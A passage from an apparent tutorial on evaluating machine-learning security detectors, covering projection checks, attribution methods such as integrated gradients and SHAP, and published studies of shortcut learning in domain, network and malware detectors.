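Lee and colleagues used a t-SNE plot to study drift in their own DGA detector. They sampled 25,000 names and plotted them in three periods, using the 1,024 numbers that the detector calculates for each name. The distance between the centres of the benign and DGA names fell from 86.5 in 2017–2019 to 79.2 in 2020–2022 and 76.8 in 2023–2025, which they interpret as the two classes converging. If these are distances in the plot, they are weak evidence, and the modeler should recalculate them from the original 1,024 numbers. Their tests of three earlier detectors are better evidence of drift, because those detectors missed many more DGA names as the gap between training and testing grew.

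The plot is more useful for finding errors to examine. The benign names the detector wrongly flagged included romanised Chinese names such as hexieshaanxi, acronyms such as jgpnis (public transport in the Serbian city of Niš) and three-letter names such as ord. Many of the DGA names it missed came from the Gazavat family, whose hyphenated names resemble benign names near them on the plot.

A modeler can turn each of these observations into a slice of the data and measure the detector's error rate on it. For example, if the detector wrongly flagged 8% of three-letter benign names but only 1% of longer ones, that would confirm the pattern without relying on the plot. The remedies would probably differ. Adding more romanised Chinese names to the training data might fix the errors on such names, but a three-letter name contains so little information that the detector may need another input, such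 as how often the company's machines look the name up.

### Checking a pattern in the original data

The easiest way to check a projection is to run it again. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) produced up to 1,000 UMAP plots for each of 31 datasets, using the default settings. For some datasets the plots hardly changed between runs, but for others the number of apparent clusters changed, so two analysts with the same data and settings could disagree about how many groups there are.

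A stable plot can also be wrong. When Nylund and colleagues projected points from a single cloud with no clusters, nearly every run showed the same false patches of high and low density. They suggest running the projection several times, adding a little random noise or leaving out some of the points each time, and then plotting each point's median position. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false structure with little effect on average measures of plot quality, but larger amounts damaged the fine detail. These tests kept UMAP's number of neighbours at the default of 15, so the modeler should also vary that setting.

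Another check measures how well the plot preserves neighbourhoods. For each point i, the modeler finds its k nearest neighbours in the original data (A_i) and in the plot (B_i), then counts how many appear in both. The average over n points is

preservation = (1/n) × Σ |A_i ∩ B_i| / k

If 7 of a point's 10 nearest neighbours are the same in both, that point scores 0.7. Colouring the points by their scores shows which parts of the plot are unreliable. However, this measure can't detect an exaggerated gap. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the order of any point's neighbours, so the impostor dataset would score exactly as well as the original.

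The silhouette score can detect the difference. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the clusters are far apart, and a score near 0 means they hardly separate. In the earlier example, distances of 1 and 2 give a score of 0.5, while distances of 10 and 10.15 give about 0.015. The modeler has to calculate the score from the original distances, because the plot would give both datasets the same score.

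Groups can still be real when the silhouette score is low. Random noise across thousands of features can add roughly the same amount to every squared distance and hide a real difference, and Bergam and colleagues note that t-SNE may be useful for filtering out such noise. To check whether a layer distinguishes chir from chinad, the modeler could train a simple classifier on that layer's activations and test it on names left out of training. If the classifier separates the two classes, the layer contains the information, even if the plot doesn't show it.

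### Grouping anomalies without labels

Anomaly detectors often have no labelled attacks to learn from or to be judged against, so the modeler can't build a confusion matrix. The modeler can still group the events with high scores and ask an analyst what each group represents.

Montambault, Brumar and colleagues (2022), in *PIXAL*, present a tool that does this with readable conditions called predicates. In a SOC, a predicate might be "server is backup-2 and hour is between 2 and 4". The algorithm starts with single conditions and adds others, keeping each addition only if it strengthens the evidence that events in the group have different anomaly scores from the rest. It measures the evidence with a Bayes factor:

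K = Pr(scores | the group differs) / Pr(scores | the group does not differ)

On the scale PIXAL uses, a K below 3.2 is little or no evidence and a K above 100 is decisive. The groups can overlap, so one event might belong both to a group defined by its server and to another defined by its hour. This gives the analyst several possible causes to investigate. The tool also lists other attributes that correlate with the scores in a group.

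Because the algorithm searches through many combinations, some predicates will have a high K by chance, so a SOC should test them on later events. A high K also doesn't mean that the events are harmful. In the demonstration on sales data, the top three predicates picked out tables, machines and copiers, which had high scores because they cost more than the other products. In a SOC, dismissing a whole group as harmless saves time, but analysts could then miss an attack that falls within that group.

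PIXAL's evaluation provides no evidence that it works in a SOC. Montambault and colleagues showed the sales example to three analysts, two from health care and one from an academic institution. All three thought PIXAL would help them reason about anomalies, but the study didn't measure whether they found causes faster or more accurately. The search takes about 10 seconds for 10,000 rows with 10 columns, more than 20 minutes for 100,000 rows with 30 columns, and hours for a million rows with 100 columns. A SOC with a million events a day would probably have to run it overnight or on a sample.

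An earlier prototype let analysts steer the search as it ran, which made the search much faster. But the analysts were often unsure which attributes to favour, and they sometimes made rushed choices or steered the search toward a cause they already suspected. In the final design, analysts edit the results only after the search finishes.

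## Explaining a group of errors and testing the explanation

After grouping similar errors, the modeler needs to find which part of the input causes them. The cause is often a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in the training data but has no dependable link to maliciousness. The compression tool mentioned earlier is one example. An explanation of the detector's verdicts can point to a likely shortcut. To confirm it, the modeler has to change the suspected feature and see whether the verdicts change.

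### Attribution and integrated gradients

An attribution for a domain name gives each character a number that measures its contribution to the prediction. The number is positive if the character supports the verdict and negative if it counts against it.

Integrated gradients is an attribution method for neural networks. It compares the input with a baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of any signal. Along a straight line from the baseline to the input, the method measures how quickly the score changes with each feature, then averages the results. For feature i,

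IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i] dα

where F is the detector's score, x is the input, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

Suppose a detector uses two facts about a program: p is 1 if the program is packed, and n is 1 if it contacts an unknown server. Otherwise they are 0. The score is

F = 0.3p + 0.6pn

A packed program that contacts an unknown server scores 0.9. With a baseline of p = 0 and n = 0, both features equal α at every point on the line. The gradient is 0.3 + 0.6n for p and 0.6p for n:

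| α | Gradient for p | Gradient for n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Each feature changes by 1 between the baseline and the input, so the attributions are 0.6 for packing and 0.3 for the server. They add up to 0.9, the difference between the program's score and the baseline's. The gradients at the input, 0.9 and 0.6, add up to 1.5.

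The attributions depend on the baseline, so anyone reading them needs to know which baseline was used. If the baseline is a packed program that contacts no server (p = 1, n = 0), packing gets 0 and the server gets 0.6. These attributions explain why the program scores higher than another packed program. The earlier attributions are also correct, but they explain why it scores higher than an unpacked program that contacts no server.

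### SHAP and surrogate models

SHAP, another attribution method, adds the features one at a time and records how much each one raises the score. It then averages each feature's increases over every possible order. In the example, adding packing first raises the score by 0.3, and the server then adds 0.6. Adding the server first changes nothing, and packing then adds 0.9. The averages are 0.6 for packing and 0.3 for the server. They match integrated gradients here, but the two methods can disagree on other detectors. SHAP doesn't need gradients, so it also works on models made of decision trees. With many features there are too many orders to try, so general-purpose versions use a sample of them.

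A surrogate is a simple model trained to copy the detector's verdicts. LIME fits one to variations of a single input, so it explains only the verdict on that input. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, by Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), instead fits a decision tree to the whole detector. They note that such a tree reflects the detector's computation only if it approximates the detector well.

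All these methods may run the detector on inputs that can't exist, such as the half-packed program at α = 0.5. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* that the explanation then depends partly on how the detector behaves outside the range of real traffic. One of their rules for valid inputs is that only a TCP connection can have TCP flags.

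### From an attribution to a test

A suspicious attribution alone does not prove that a detector relies on a shortcut. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza et al., 2025) applied integrated gradients to MalConv and BBDNN, two neural networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. It used an empty file as the baseline and measured how much of the attribution went to slack bytes, the unused space that a compiler leaves between sections.

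| | Slack bytes | Program code |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign files | 26% | 54% |
| MalConv, malware | 9% | 51% |
| BBDNN, benign files | 41% | 48% |
| BBDNN, malware | 11% | 55% |

Slack bytes normally do nothing, so 41% would be alarming if it held for other files. The sample contained only 420 files, and all the benign ones came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation, so the result may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its own programs. Perasso and colleagues also didn't change the slack bytes to see whether the verdicts changed. That would be a direct test, because the programs should still run as before.

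A complete investigation goes further:

1. The modeler calculates attributions for the errors and for similar inputs that the detector judged correctly.
2. A clustering algorithm groups inputs with similar attributions.
3. The modeler reads examples from each cluster and checks how often the highlighted feature occurs in each class of the training data.
4. The modeler states the suspected shortcut as a prediction that could fail, such as "adding this prefix will turn detected names into misses".
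5. The modeler changes only that feature, keeps the inputs realistic, and counts how many verdicts change.
6. The modeler retrains the detector without the feature and measures the effect on detection and false alarms.

### Five shortcuts in a domain detector

In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) carried out all these steps on detectors of domain generation algorithms (DGAs). They studied ResNet, a deep neural network whose only input is the domain name. They used names from failed lookups because most generated names are never registered. The benign names came from the RWTH Aachen campus network in autumn 2017.

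They compared 20 attribution methods, chose five, including integrated gradients, and applied them to about 1.2 million names outside the networks' training data. For each method and class, they clustered the names by their character attributions and displayed each name as a heatmap, with green for characters that supported the verdict and red for those that counted against it. They read the clusters by hand and found five suspected shortcuts, which they call biases.

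| Suspected shortcut | Pattern in the training data |
|---|---|
| Length | No malicious name was longer than 59 characters |
| Number of subdomains | Benign names had 7.12 dots on average, malicious names 1.08 |
| The prefix "www." | It began 3,382 benign names and 183 malicious ones |
| Top-level domain | 274 of the 413 endings of benign names never occurred in malicious names |
| Validity or diversity | 7.64% of benign names were invalid and no malicious ones were; many benign names belonged to the university |

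The heatmaps highlighted dots rather than length or subdomains directly, and Drichel and Meyer guessed that the network used the dots to infer both properties. To test this, they modified a DGA called Qadars, which normally produces 12 characters followed by an ending such as .com, to produce names of every possible length. The share of names classified as benign jumped at 69, 133 and 197 characters. Each part of a domain name can have at most 63 characters, so these are the lengths at which a name needs another dot. Between the jumps, the benign share fell as the names grew longer. The extra dots therefore seem to have contributed more to the errors than length itself.

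To test the effect of the top-level domain, they trained the two-class detector without any names from a DGA called Mirai and then tested it on those names. It caught every Mirai name ending in .online or .tech and missed every one ending in .support. The same algorithm generates all of these names, so the difference must come from the ending. The training data contained no .tech names either. The attributions suggest that the detector reacted to the final "ch", because the training data contained 2,063 malicious names ending in .ch and only 51 benign ones. The detector classified the .tech names correctly but for the wrong reason, which a table of errors would not have revealed.

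The prefix test is the clearest. Drichel and Meyer took the malicious names that the detectors had caught, 585,907 on average, and put "www." in front of each. The detectors then missed 434,916 of them (74.23%). This shows that the detectors used the prefix as a shortcut, since adding it doesn't change how the rest of the name was generated. Any malware author could add it too. Well under 1% of the training names had the prefix, so detectors can learn a shortcut from a rare feature. The prefix also adds a dot, and some of the misses may come from the resulting change in the number of subdomains. Adding a different three-letter prefix to the same names would separate the two effects.

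A modeler could have found several of these suspects by counting features in each class, without any attributions. BiasSeeker, a tool from *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), automates part of that search in encrypted network traffic. It ranks every field in a packet by how much it reveals about the label, adjusted for chance agreement. A person then looks for highly ranked fields that have no plausible link to the class, such as checksums. Wang and colleagues argue that this avoids depending on one model or explanation method. But a ranking of single fields can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another, and it can't show which fields a detector uses. Drichel and Meyer found the network's reaction to "ch" in .tech only by examining its attributions.

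### The cost of removing the shortcuts

To remove the shortcuts, Drichel and Meyer gave the detector only the effective second-level domain of each name, such as "example" from www.shop.example.com. Adding "www." or changing the ending then no longer affects the verdict. They also removed invalid names and kept only one name for each second-level domain, so that the detector couldn't score well by recognising the university's own domain. These changes reduced the difference in length between the classes but did not eliminate it. Shortening every name to the same length would have created a new weakness, because attackers could hide the telltale characters in the part that was cut off.

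The table shows the results of four-fold cross-validation for the two-class detector.

| Input | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, full names | 99.98% | 0.26% |
| Valid, varied data, full names | 98.07% | 4.24% |
| The same without top-level domains | 97.95% | 7.13% |
| The same without subdomains | 93.70% | 7.56% |
| Second-level domain only | 88.82% | 10.54% |

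Detection fell from 99.98% to 88.8%, and false positives rose from 0.26% to 10.5%. Part of this change comes from a harder test, which leaves out the invalid names and the repeated university names. Removing them made the false-positive rate in the second row 16 times as high as in the first, even though the detector still receives full names. The original rate of 0.26% was low partly because so many of the benign names were easy to classify.

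Detection rates also differ widely between DGAs, which the average doesn't show. The restricted detector caught every name from some DGAs and none from two, Redyms and Ud3. An infected machine usually looks up many generated names, so a detector that misses one name in nine would rarely miss an infection, but it would miss all of a DGA's infections if it caught none of that DGA's names.

### Why a real network gave different figures

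Drichel and Meyer then trained a restricted detector on data available by November 2017 and tested it on domain names from April 2019. The benign names came from Siemens networks in Asia, Europe and the United States, and the malicious ones came from the 46 DGAs active that month.

| | Cross-validation | Real-network test |
|---|---|---|
| Benign names | University, each second-level domain once | Siemens, about 311 million, repeats included |
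| Dates | Training and test data mixed | Test about 17 months after training |
| Detection rate | 88.8% | 85.7% |
| False-positive rate | 10.5% | 0.51% |

The false-positive rate was about 20 times lower on a newer dataset from another organisation, even though that dataset should be harder. The main reason is probably that the harmless domains the detector classifies correctly appear more often than the ones it wrongly flags. Suppose a network has 100 harmless second-level domains and the detector wrongly flags 10 of them. If each domain counts once, the false-positive rate is 10%. If each of the other 90 appears 20 times and the flagged ones appear once, the rate is 10 out of 1,810, or 0.55%. Another difference is that some common domains may occur in both the university's and the company's traffic, whereas cross-validation guaranteed that the detector had never seen a benign test domain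 in training.

The 0.51% is therefore closer to what a SOC would see across its whole traffic, and the 10.5% is more informative about names that are new to the detector. The detection rates aren't directly comparable either, because the real-network figure is an average over 46 DGAs, each weighted equally. Four of those DGAs were unknown when the training data ended. The detector caught every name from three of them but only 14.84% from the fourth, Nymaim2.

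Even 0.51% of 311 million names is about 1.6 million false alarms in a month, or more than 50,000 a day. A higher threshold could cut the false-positive rate to between 0.1% and 0.2%, but the detection rate would fall to between 67% and 78%. Drichel and Meyer conclude that a SOC shouldn't act on the verdict for a single name and should at least combine the verdicts for all the names one machine looks up.

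### Using disagreement as a warning

Because the restricted detector misses whole DGAs, Drichel and Meyer propose running it beside the full one and comparing their verdicts.

| Restricted detector | Full detector | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign | The name is probably harmless |
| Malicious | Benign | An attacker may be exploiting a shortcut |
| Benign | Malicious | Detecting this DGA may require the subdomains or the ending |
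| Malicious | Malicious | A DGA very likely generated the name |

The second row would catch many malicious names disguised with "www.", because the restricted detector never receives the prefix. But it would also include many of the restricted detector's ordinary false alarms, which could reach tens of thousands a day on a network as large as Siemens's. Drichel and Meyer don't report how often the two detectors disagree on harmless traffic, and a SOC would need that figure before treating disagreement as an alert.

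Drichel and Meyer also designed a display for analysts. One view covers the whole network and another covers a single machine. Both list the domain names, how often machines looked them up, and the verdicts of the full detector, the restricted detector and a third model that identifies the DGA. A heatmap shows which characters influenced the third model. Another panel lists the share of malicious verdicts for each machine. The analyst can go from any name to the cluster of names with similar attributions and get a text pattern that matches the whole cluster, which may help find other machines with the same infection. The published screens use mock data, and Drichel and Meyer left an evaluation with analysts to future work.

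### Decision trees extracted from network detectors

Character heatmaps work well for domain names because people can read them. For network traffic, a feature may be one byte or one bit, and a list of attributions for thousands of bits means little to anyone. Trustee, a tool presented by Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, instead summarises a detector as a small decision tree. It works as follows:

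1. Trustee runs the detector on a dataset, normally its training data, and records the verdicts.
2. It draws a random sample, for example 30% of the data, and trains a tree to predict the detector's verdicts instead of the true labels.
3. It finds inputs on which the tree and the detector disagree, adds them to the data and trains another tree. After perhaps 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest agreement with the detector.
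4. It prunes this tree to the branches that cover the most inputs, such as the top ten.
5. It repeats the whole process, for example ten times, and outputs the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The tool also produces a report showing the tree, the share of inputs in each branch and the distribution of the important features. An expert has to decide whether the rules make sense.

One detector that Jacobs and colleagues examined was a neural network that distinguishes VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. The tree extracted from the network reproduced all of its verdicts on the test data using only three bytes, all in the packet headers. Those bytes were enough because of a fault in the dataset. The non-VPN recordings included Ethernet headers, which identify machines on the local network, but about 90% of the VPN samples did not, so the same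 byte position held different information in the two classes.

Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to values typical of non-VPN traffic. By the tree's rules, the network should have misclassified all of them. They also altered longer stretches of the input:

| Bytes altered | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
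| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect, so the tree had matched the network's verdicts without describing how the network reached them. The headers contained several shortcuts, any of which could produce the same verdicts on the original data. The larger changes support the general suspicion that the network relied on the start of each input, but less strongly than they appear to, because randomly altering bytes also makes an input unlike anything in the training data. Altering 128 bytes in a later part of the input would show how much of the fall came from this unfamiliarity.

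Another case involved Heartbleed, an attack that makes a vulnerable server send back data from its memory. A published detector identified it perfectly, and the top rule of the extracted tree separated every Heartbleed sample by the size of the largest packet the server sent. In the training data, the attacker had also kept the connection open between requests, which made the total time between the server's packets unusually long. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with similar packet sizes but closed the connection after each one. The detector missed all of them. This shows that it had learned details specific to one recording of the attack, and that the top rule was incomplete, because that rule alone should have caught the new attacks.

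The detector nPrintML reads 4,480 values representing the bits of packet headers, which gave it even more possible shortcuts. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers by one. Attacks in the training data came from outside the network and benign traffic came from inside, so the counter revealed the traffic's origin. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and other prominent ones, retraining each time, until only the TCP options remained, and the F1 was still 0.990. On traffic from a university campus, the original detector's average F1 was 0.282, and it missed every denial-of-service attempt. The campus labels came from a rule-based system, so some may be wrong, but label errors are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

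Jacobs and colleagues also used Trustee to confirm the earlier suspicion that Kitsune detects the Mirai attack in its test recording mainly by packet volume. When they spaced out the attack's packets, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range of normal traffic.

The researchers acknowledge that one shortcut is enough to show that a detector is untrustworthy, but that a detector may be unsound even when they find none. They could study only detectors with published code and data, so these cases can't show how common the problem is.

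An alternative to deleting a feature is to collect new training data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a platform for doing this whenever a tree reveals a shortcut. In its example, nearly all the machines producing benign traffic had the same time-to-live value because of the way the campus network was built. After a change to the data collection, new trees revealed a second shortcut, based on a TCP window size. After another round of collection, the trees showed no obvious shortcut. This approach can preserve a useful feature, but it requires control over how the data are produced, which a SOC that buys its detector doesn't have.

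### Retraining without the suspect features

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) shows why a suspicious pattern in the data still needs a test. It examined 3.6 million network flows from a testbed of internet-connected devices. In six of the seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine, so its address looked like an obvious shortcut for a detector to learn. The researchers who built the testbed had also recorded each attack type in its own period, which made the time of a flow another possible shortcut.

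Roy and Minu retrained four kinds of model with different sets of features, keeping each recording entirely in either the training or the test data. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a model made of decision trees. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attack and benign traffic. The standard deviations come from three different splits.

| Features | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Behaviour, ports, application data and host addresses | 88.4% ± 6.4 |
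| The same without host addresses | 88.1% ± 6.5 |
| Behaviour only, such as packet sizes and timing | 92.6% ± 8.2 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.3% ± 0.4 |

Removing the addresses made almost no difference. Either the model hardly used them or, as with nPrintML, other features took their place. Adding timestamps raised the score to 99.3%, but that gain would disappear in a real network, where attacks don't follow the testbed's schedule. The apparent improvement from using behaviour alone is less certain, because the results varied a lot between splits.

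Removing ports and application data also lowered the detection rate for DNS beaconing from 27.78% to zero. In this attack, an infected device regularly contacts its operator through domain lookups. Beaconing made up only 1,611 of the 741,907 attack flows, so the drop barely affected the overall score. Some of the removed features evidently helped the detector identify this attack.

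## Checking whether the explanation itself can be trusted

An attribution can highlight what an expert would have chosen and still misdescribe how the detector reached its score. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. The code it examined copied 100 characters into a space meant for 50. LIME highlighted the copying command and counted an earlier command, which filled the source text, as evidence against a flaw. Integrated gradients highlighted the earlier command instead. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's version because the overflow happens during the copy, but the network may have learned something quite different from what the programmer knows.

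An explanation can seem odd and still be accurate. In the same study, a detector of malicious PDF files gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document. The network had probably learned this shortcut from a coincidence in its training data. A modeler who discarded implausible explanations would have missed it.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, cite earlier tests on image models in which some widely used explanation methods produced heatmaps unrelated to the model's parameters. A simple filter that outlines the objects in a photograph can also look like an explanation, even though it does not use the model. An explanation that looks plausible therefore still needs to be tested for faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computes.

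### Testing faithfulness by removing features

If an explanation is faithful, removing the features it ranks highest should change the score quickly. Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 0.96. The modeler removes the features ranked highest by each of two explanation methods and, as a control, removes features at random.

| Features removed | Method A | Method B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
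| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average area under the curve | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The last row is calculated in the same way as the area under time, but using the number of removed features instead of months. A lower area is better, so Method A found the features that mattered most. Method B did only slightly better than chance until the third feature was removed. A result from one file is weak evidence, so the modeler averages the results over many files.

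The modeler can also keep the top features and remove everything else. Suppose the score is 0.90 with only Method A's top three features. The drop from removing these features, 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76, is the explanation's comprehensiveness, which should be high. The drop from keeping only these features, 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06, is its sufficiency, which should be low by this definition.

Both measures are useful because features can duplicate each other. If either of two features is enough to trigger an alert, removing one doesn't change the score, even though that feature alone would keep it high.

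### Sparsity, stability, completeness and speed

Even a faithful explanation may be of little use if it is too long to read. An analyst can't read thousands of features, so most attributions should be close to zero. Warnecke and colleagues measure this sparsity by scaling the attributions to run from −1 to 1 and calculating the share that lies within a distance r of zero. If 90 of 100 attributions lie within 0.1 of zero, the share at r = 0.1 is 0.9. The sparsity score is the area under the curve of this share plotted against r. For one malicious Android app, 14 features had an attribution above 0.2 under one method, and 2,048 did under another.

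Stability means that the method gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same input. The usual measure is overlap, the share of the top features that two runs have in common. For example, two lists of ten features that share four have an overlap of 0.4. Completeness means that the method returns a usable explanation for every input. Speed also matters, because an analyst may have only minutes for an alert.

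Warnecke and colleagues measured these properties for six methods on four neural networks: VulDeePecker, the PDF detector and two Android malware detectors. Integrated gradients, plain gradients (the slope of the score at the input) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) need access to the network's internals. LRP divides the score among the nodes of each layer, working backward from the output to the input. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need only the network's outputs. LEMNA, which its developers designed for security, fits a mixture of linear models to variations of the input. The table shows averages over the four networks.

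| Method | Area after removal (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

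Integrated gradients and LRP did best overall, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them when the modeler has access to the neural network. Both methods are perfectly stable because they repeat a fixed calculation, but that calculation could be wrong in the same way every time. Results also varied widely between detectors, which the averages don't show. On VulDeePecker, LIME and integrated gradients were almost equally faithful (0.571 and 0.574). On the Android detector that reads raw program instructions, two runs of LIME shared an average of only two of their top 50 instructions.

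Completeness was a serious problem for the three methods that use only the detector's outputs. They switch features off at random and see when the verdict changes. This often changes a malicious verdict to benign, but a benign verdict usually stays benign, which leaves the methods nothing to compare. On the Android detector that uses Drebin's features, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their variations classified as malicious, and more than 65% of the whole dataset had no usable explanation. Missed attacks also receive benign verdicts, so these methods may fail on the errors that a modeler most wants to explain.

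*SoK* (2022), short for "systematization of knowledge", tested several explanation methods on three security applications. It found that methods working backward through the network were effective, but it reported problems with using them and acting on their results.

A SOC that buys its detector usually can't see inside it. Warnecke and colleagues suggest either using LIME or training a copy of the detector on its verdicts and explaining the copy. When they explained copies with LRP, the top ten features for the copy and the original overlapped by about 0.7 on one Android detector and 0.55 on the PDF detector. These overlaps are higher than those between most pairs of explanation methods, but several of the ten features an analyst sees for each copy would still not be in the original's top ten.

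### Stability after retraining

Detectors need frequent retraining, and an analyst will be confused if the explanation for the same file changes each time. Fan and colleagues tested whether explanations change in this way for Android malware detectors, using five malware collections, 10,000 benign apps and 295 features, such as permissions and system functions. Their main detectors were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained four nearly identical forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and compared the explanations.

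LIME and SHAP each had an average overlap of about 0.85, while LEMNA's was below 0.4. Anchor and LORE, which output rules instead of attributions, stayed below 0.6. For one app, LORE's rule for the 99-tree forest required that the app have no function for sending text messages, but its rule for the 100-tree forest required one, so at least one of the rules was wrong about the app.

LIME's stability here isn't comparable with the much lower stability that Warnecke and colleagues found, because their figure measures repeated runs on a single neural network and this one measures explanations across similar forests. The number of features can't fully explain the difference, since LIME's overlap was only 0.446 on their PDF detector, which had just 135 features. The type of model or the number of variations LIME used may matter more.

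Fan and colleagues also changed the features ranked most important for each app and checked whether the verdict changed. LIME did best. Changing enough of its top features changed nearly all verdicts, and changing only five changed 71% of them on one collection. LIME's features also matched human analysts' written descriptions of several malware families, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

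In another test, they expected apps from the same malware family to have similar explanations and apps from different families to have different ones. For 36 families, LIME's top five features had an average overlap of 0.840 within a family and 0.229 between families, while LEMNA's figures were 0.179 and 0.035. This test is harder to interpret because it counts low overlap within a family against the explanation method, when the detector may really recognise two variants by different features. Comparing explanations across retrained models requires the same caution, because the models can reach the same verdicts in different ways.

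### When removal creates an impossible input

In removal tests, as with altering bytes in the VPN samples, the score may fall only because the changed input is strange. For example, setting a feature to zero can create an app that calls a function without the permission it needs. Integrated gradients often uses zeros as its baseline, so a test that sets features to zero makes nearly the same comparison as the method and may favour it.

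Drichel and Meyer ran into this problem when they chose methods for their study of domain names. Deleting a character shortens the name, and length is itself a feature that the network can use. Replacing the character with the padding symbol keeps the length but puts that symbol in places where it never occurred in training. They therefore ran the removal test both ways, on 20 methods, 12 of which were variants of LRP. They kept five:

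| Method | Area, characters deleted | Area, characters replaced | Sparsity | Variation between networks | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.128 | 0.259 | 0.751 | 0.182 | Most faithful with deletion |
| B-cos | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.648 | 0.173 | Most faithful with replacement |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 0.156 | 0.228 | 0.599 | 0.104 | Most faithful with replacement on the original network |
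| LRP, alpha-2-beta-1 rule | 0.198 | 0.392 | 0.791 | 0.227 | Sparsest |
| Deep Taylor | 0.131 | 0.303 | 0.663 | 0.081 | Most stable |

Variation is the average standard deviation of the attributions across four networks trained on different parts of the data, so lower variation means more similar explanations. All 20 methods took about a hundredth of a second or less per name, so speed didn't affect the choice.

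The ranking of the explanation methods depended on how characters were removed. Integrated gradients ranked first when characters were deleted but seventh when they were replaced. The sparsest method was among the three least faithful with replacement, and in later use it sometimes highlighted only characters that counted against a verdict the network was very confident in. B-cos requires changes to the network itself, which slightly lowered the network's performance, and its explanations did not differ much from those of the other methods. Drichel and Meyer judged integrated gradients, Deep Taylor and the z-plus version of LRP the best of the five.

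Running two versions of the test shows whether a result depends on the type of damage, and a random control shows how much of the drop comes from damage alone. A better test changes the suspected feature while keeping the input valid, as Drichel and Meyer did when they put "www." in front of malicious domain names. This takes more work because someone has to know which changes leave a domain, file or connection working. It also tests only the features someone thought to change.

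### Why explanation methods disagree

Different methods often highlight different features for the same verdict. Fan and colleagues compared their five methods on the same forests and found an average overlap below 0.3. An overlap of 0.3 is still far above the roughly 0.03 expected by chance from two random lists of ten features out of 295. For one malicious app, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against.

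Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is faulty, because they measure different things. Plain gradients measure the effect of a small change at the input, a rule from Anchor describes conditions that are enough for the verdict, and SHAP compares the input with a set of background data. The choice of background can even reverse an attribution. For a detector that simply adds up its weighted features, SHAP gives each feature

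attribution = weight × (value − average value in the background data)

Suppose a machine makes 10 connections an hour to unfamiliar addresses, and each connection adds 0.05 to its score. If the background data come from office laptops, which average 2 such connections an hour, the attribution is 0.05 × (10 − 2) = 0.4. If they come from servers, which average 12, it is 0.05 × (10 − 12) = −0.1. Changing the background data can therefore make the same connections look suspicious or reassuring, even though the detector and the score stay the same.

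Integrated gradients depends on its baseline in the same way, as the example of the packed program showed. The six criteria used by Warnecke and colleagues don't cover this dependence. The modeler can repeat an explanation with several reasonable baselines and check which features keep their sign and rank. For a SOC, machines of the same type are probably the most useful background.

Agreement between methods is some reassurance if the methods work differently. LRP and the two gradient methods gave very similar results on two of the four detectors that Warnecke and colleagues tested, but all three rely on the same backward calculation through the network and could share its weaknesses. The evidence is stronger if LIME also highlights the same feature. A removal test or a valid change to the input is still better evidence than agreement between methods.

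### Uncertainty that the analyst doesn't see

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) applies several of these checks to KAIROS, a detector for SOCs. KAIROS is a neural network that takes a graph of a computer's activity as input. The nodes are processes, files and network addresses, and each edge is an event, such as a process opening a file. KAIROS gives a high anomaly score to events that it predicts poorly from earlier activity. PROVEX then uses three explanation methods to rank the edges by their importance to the alert.

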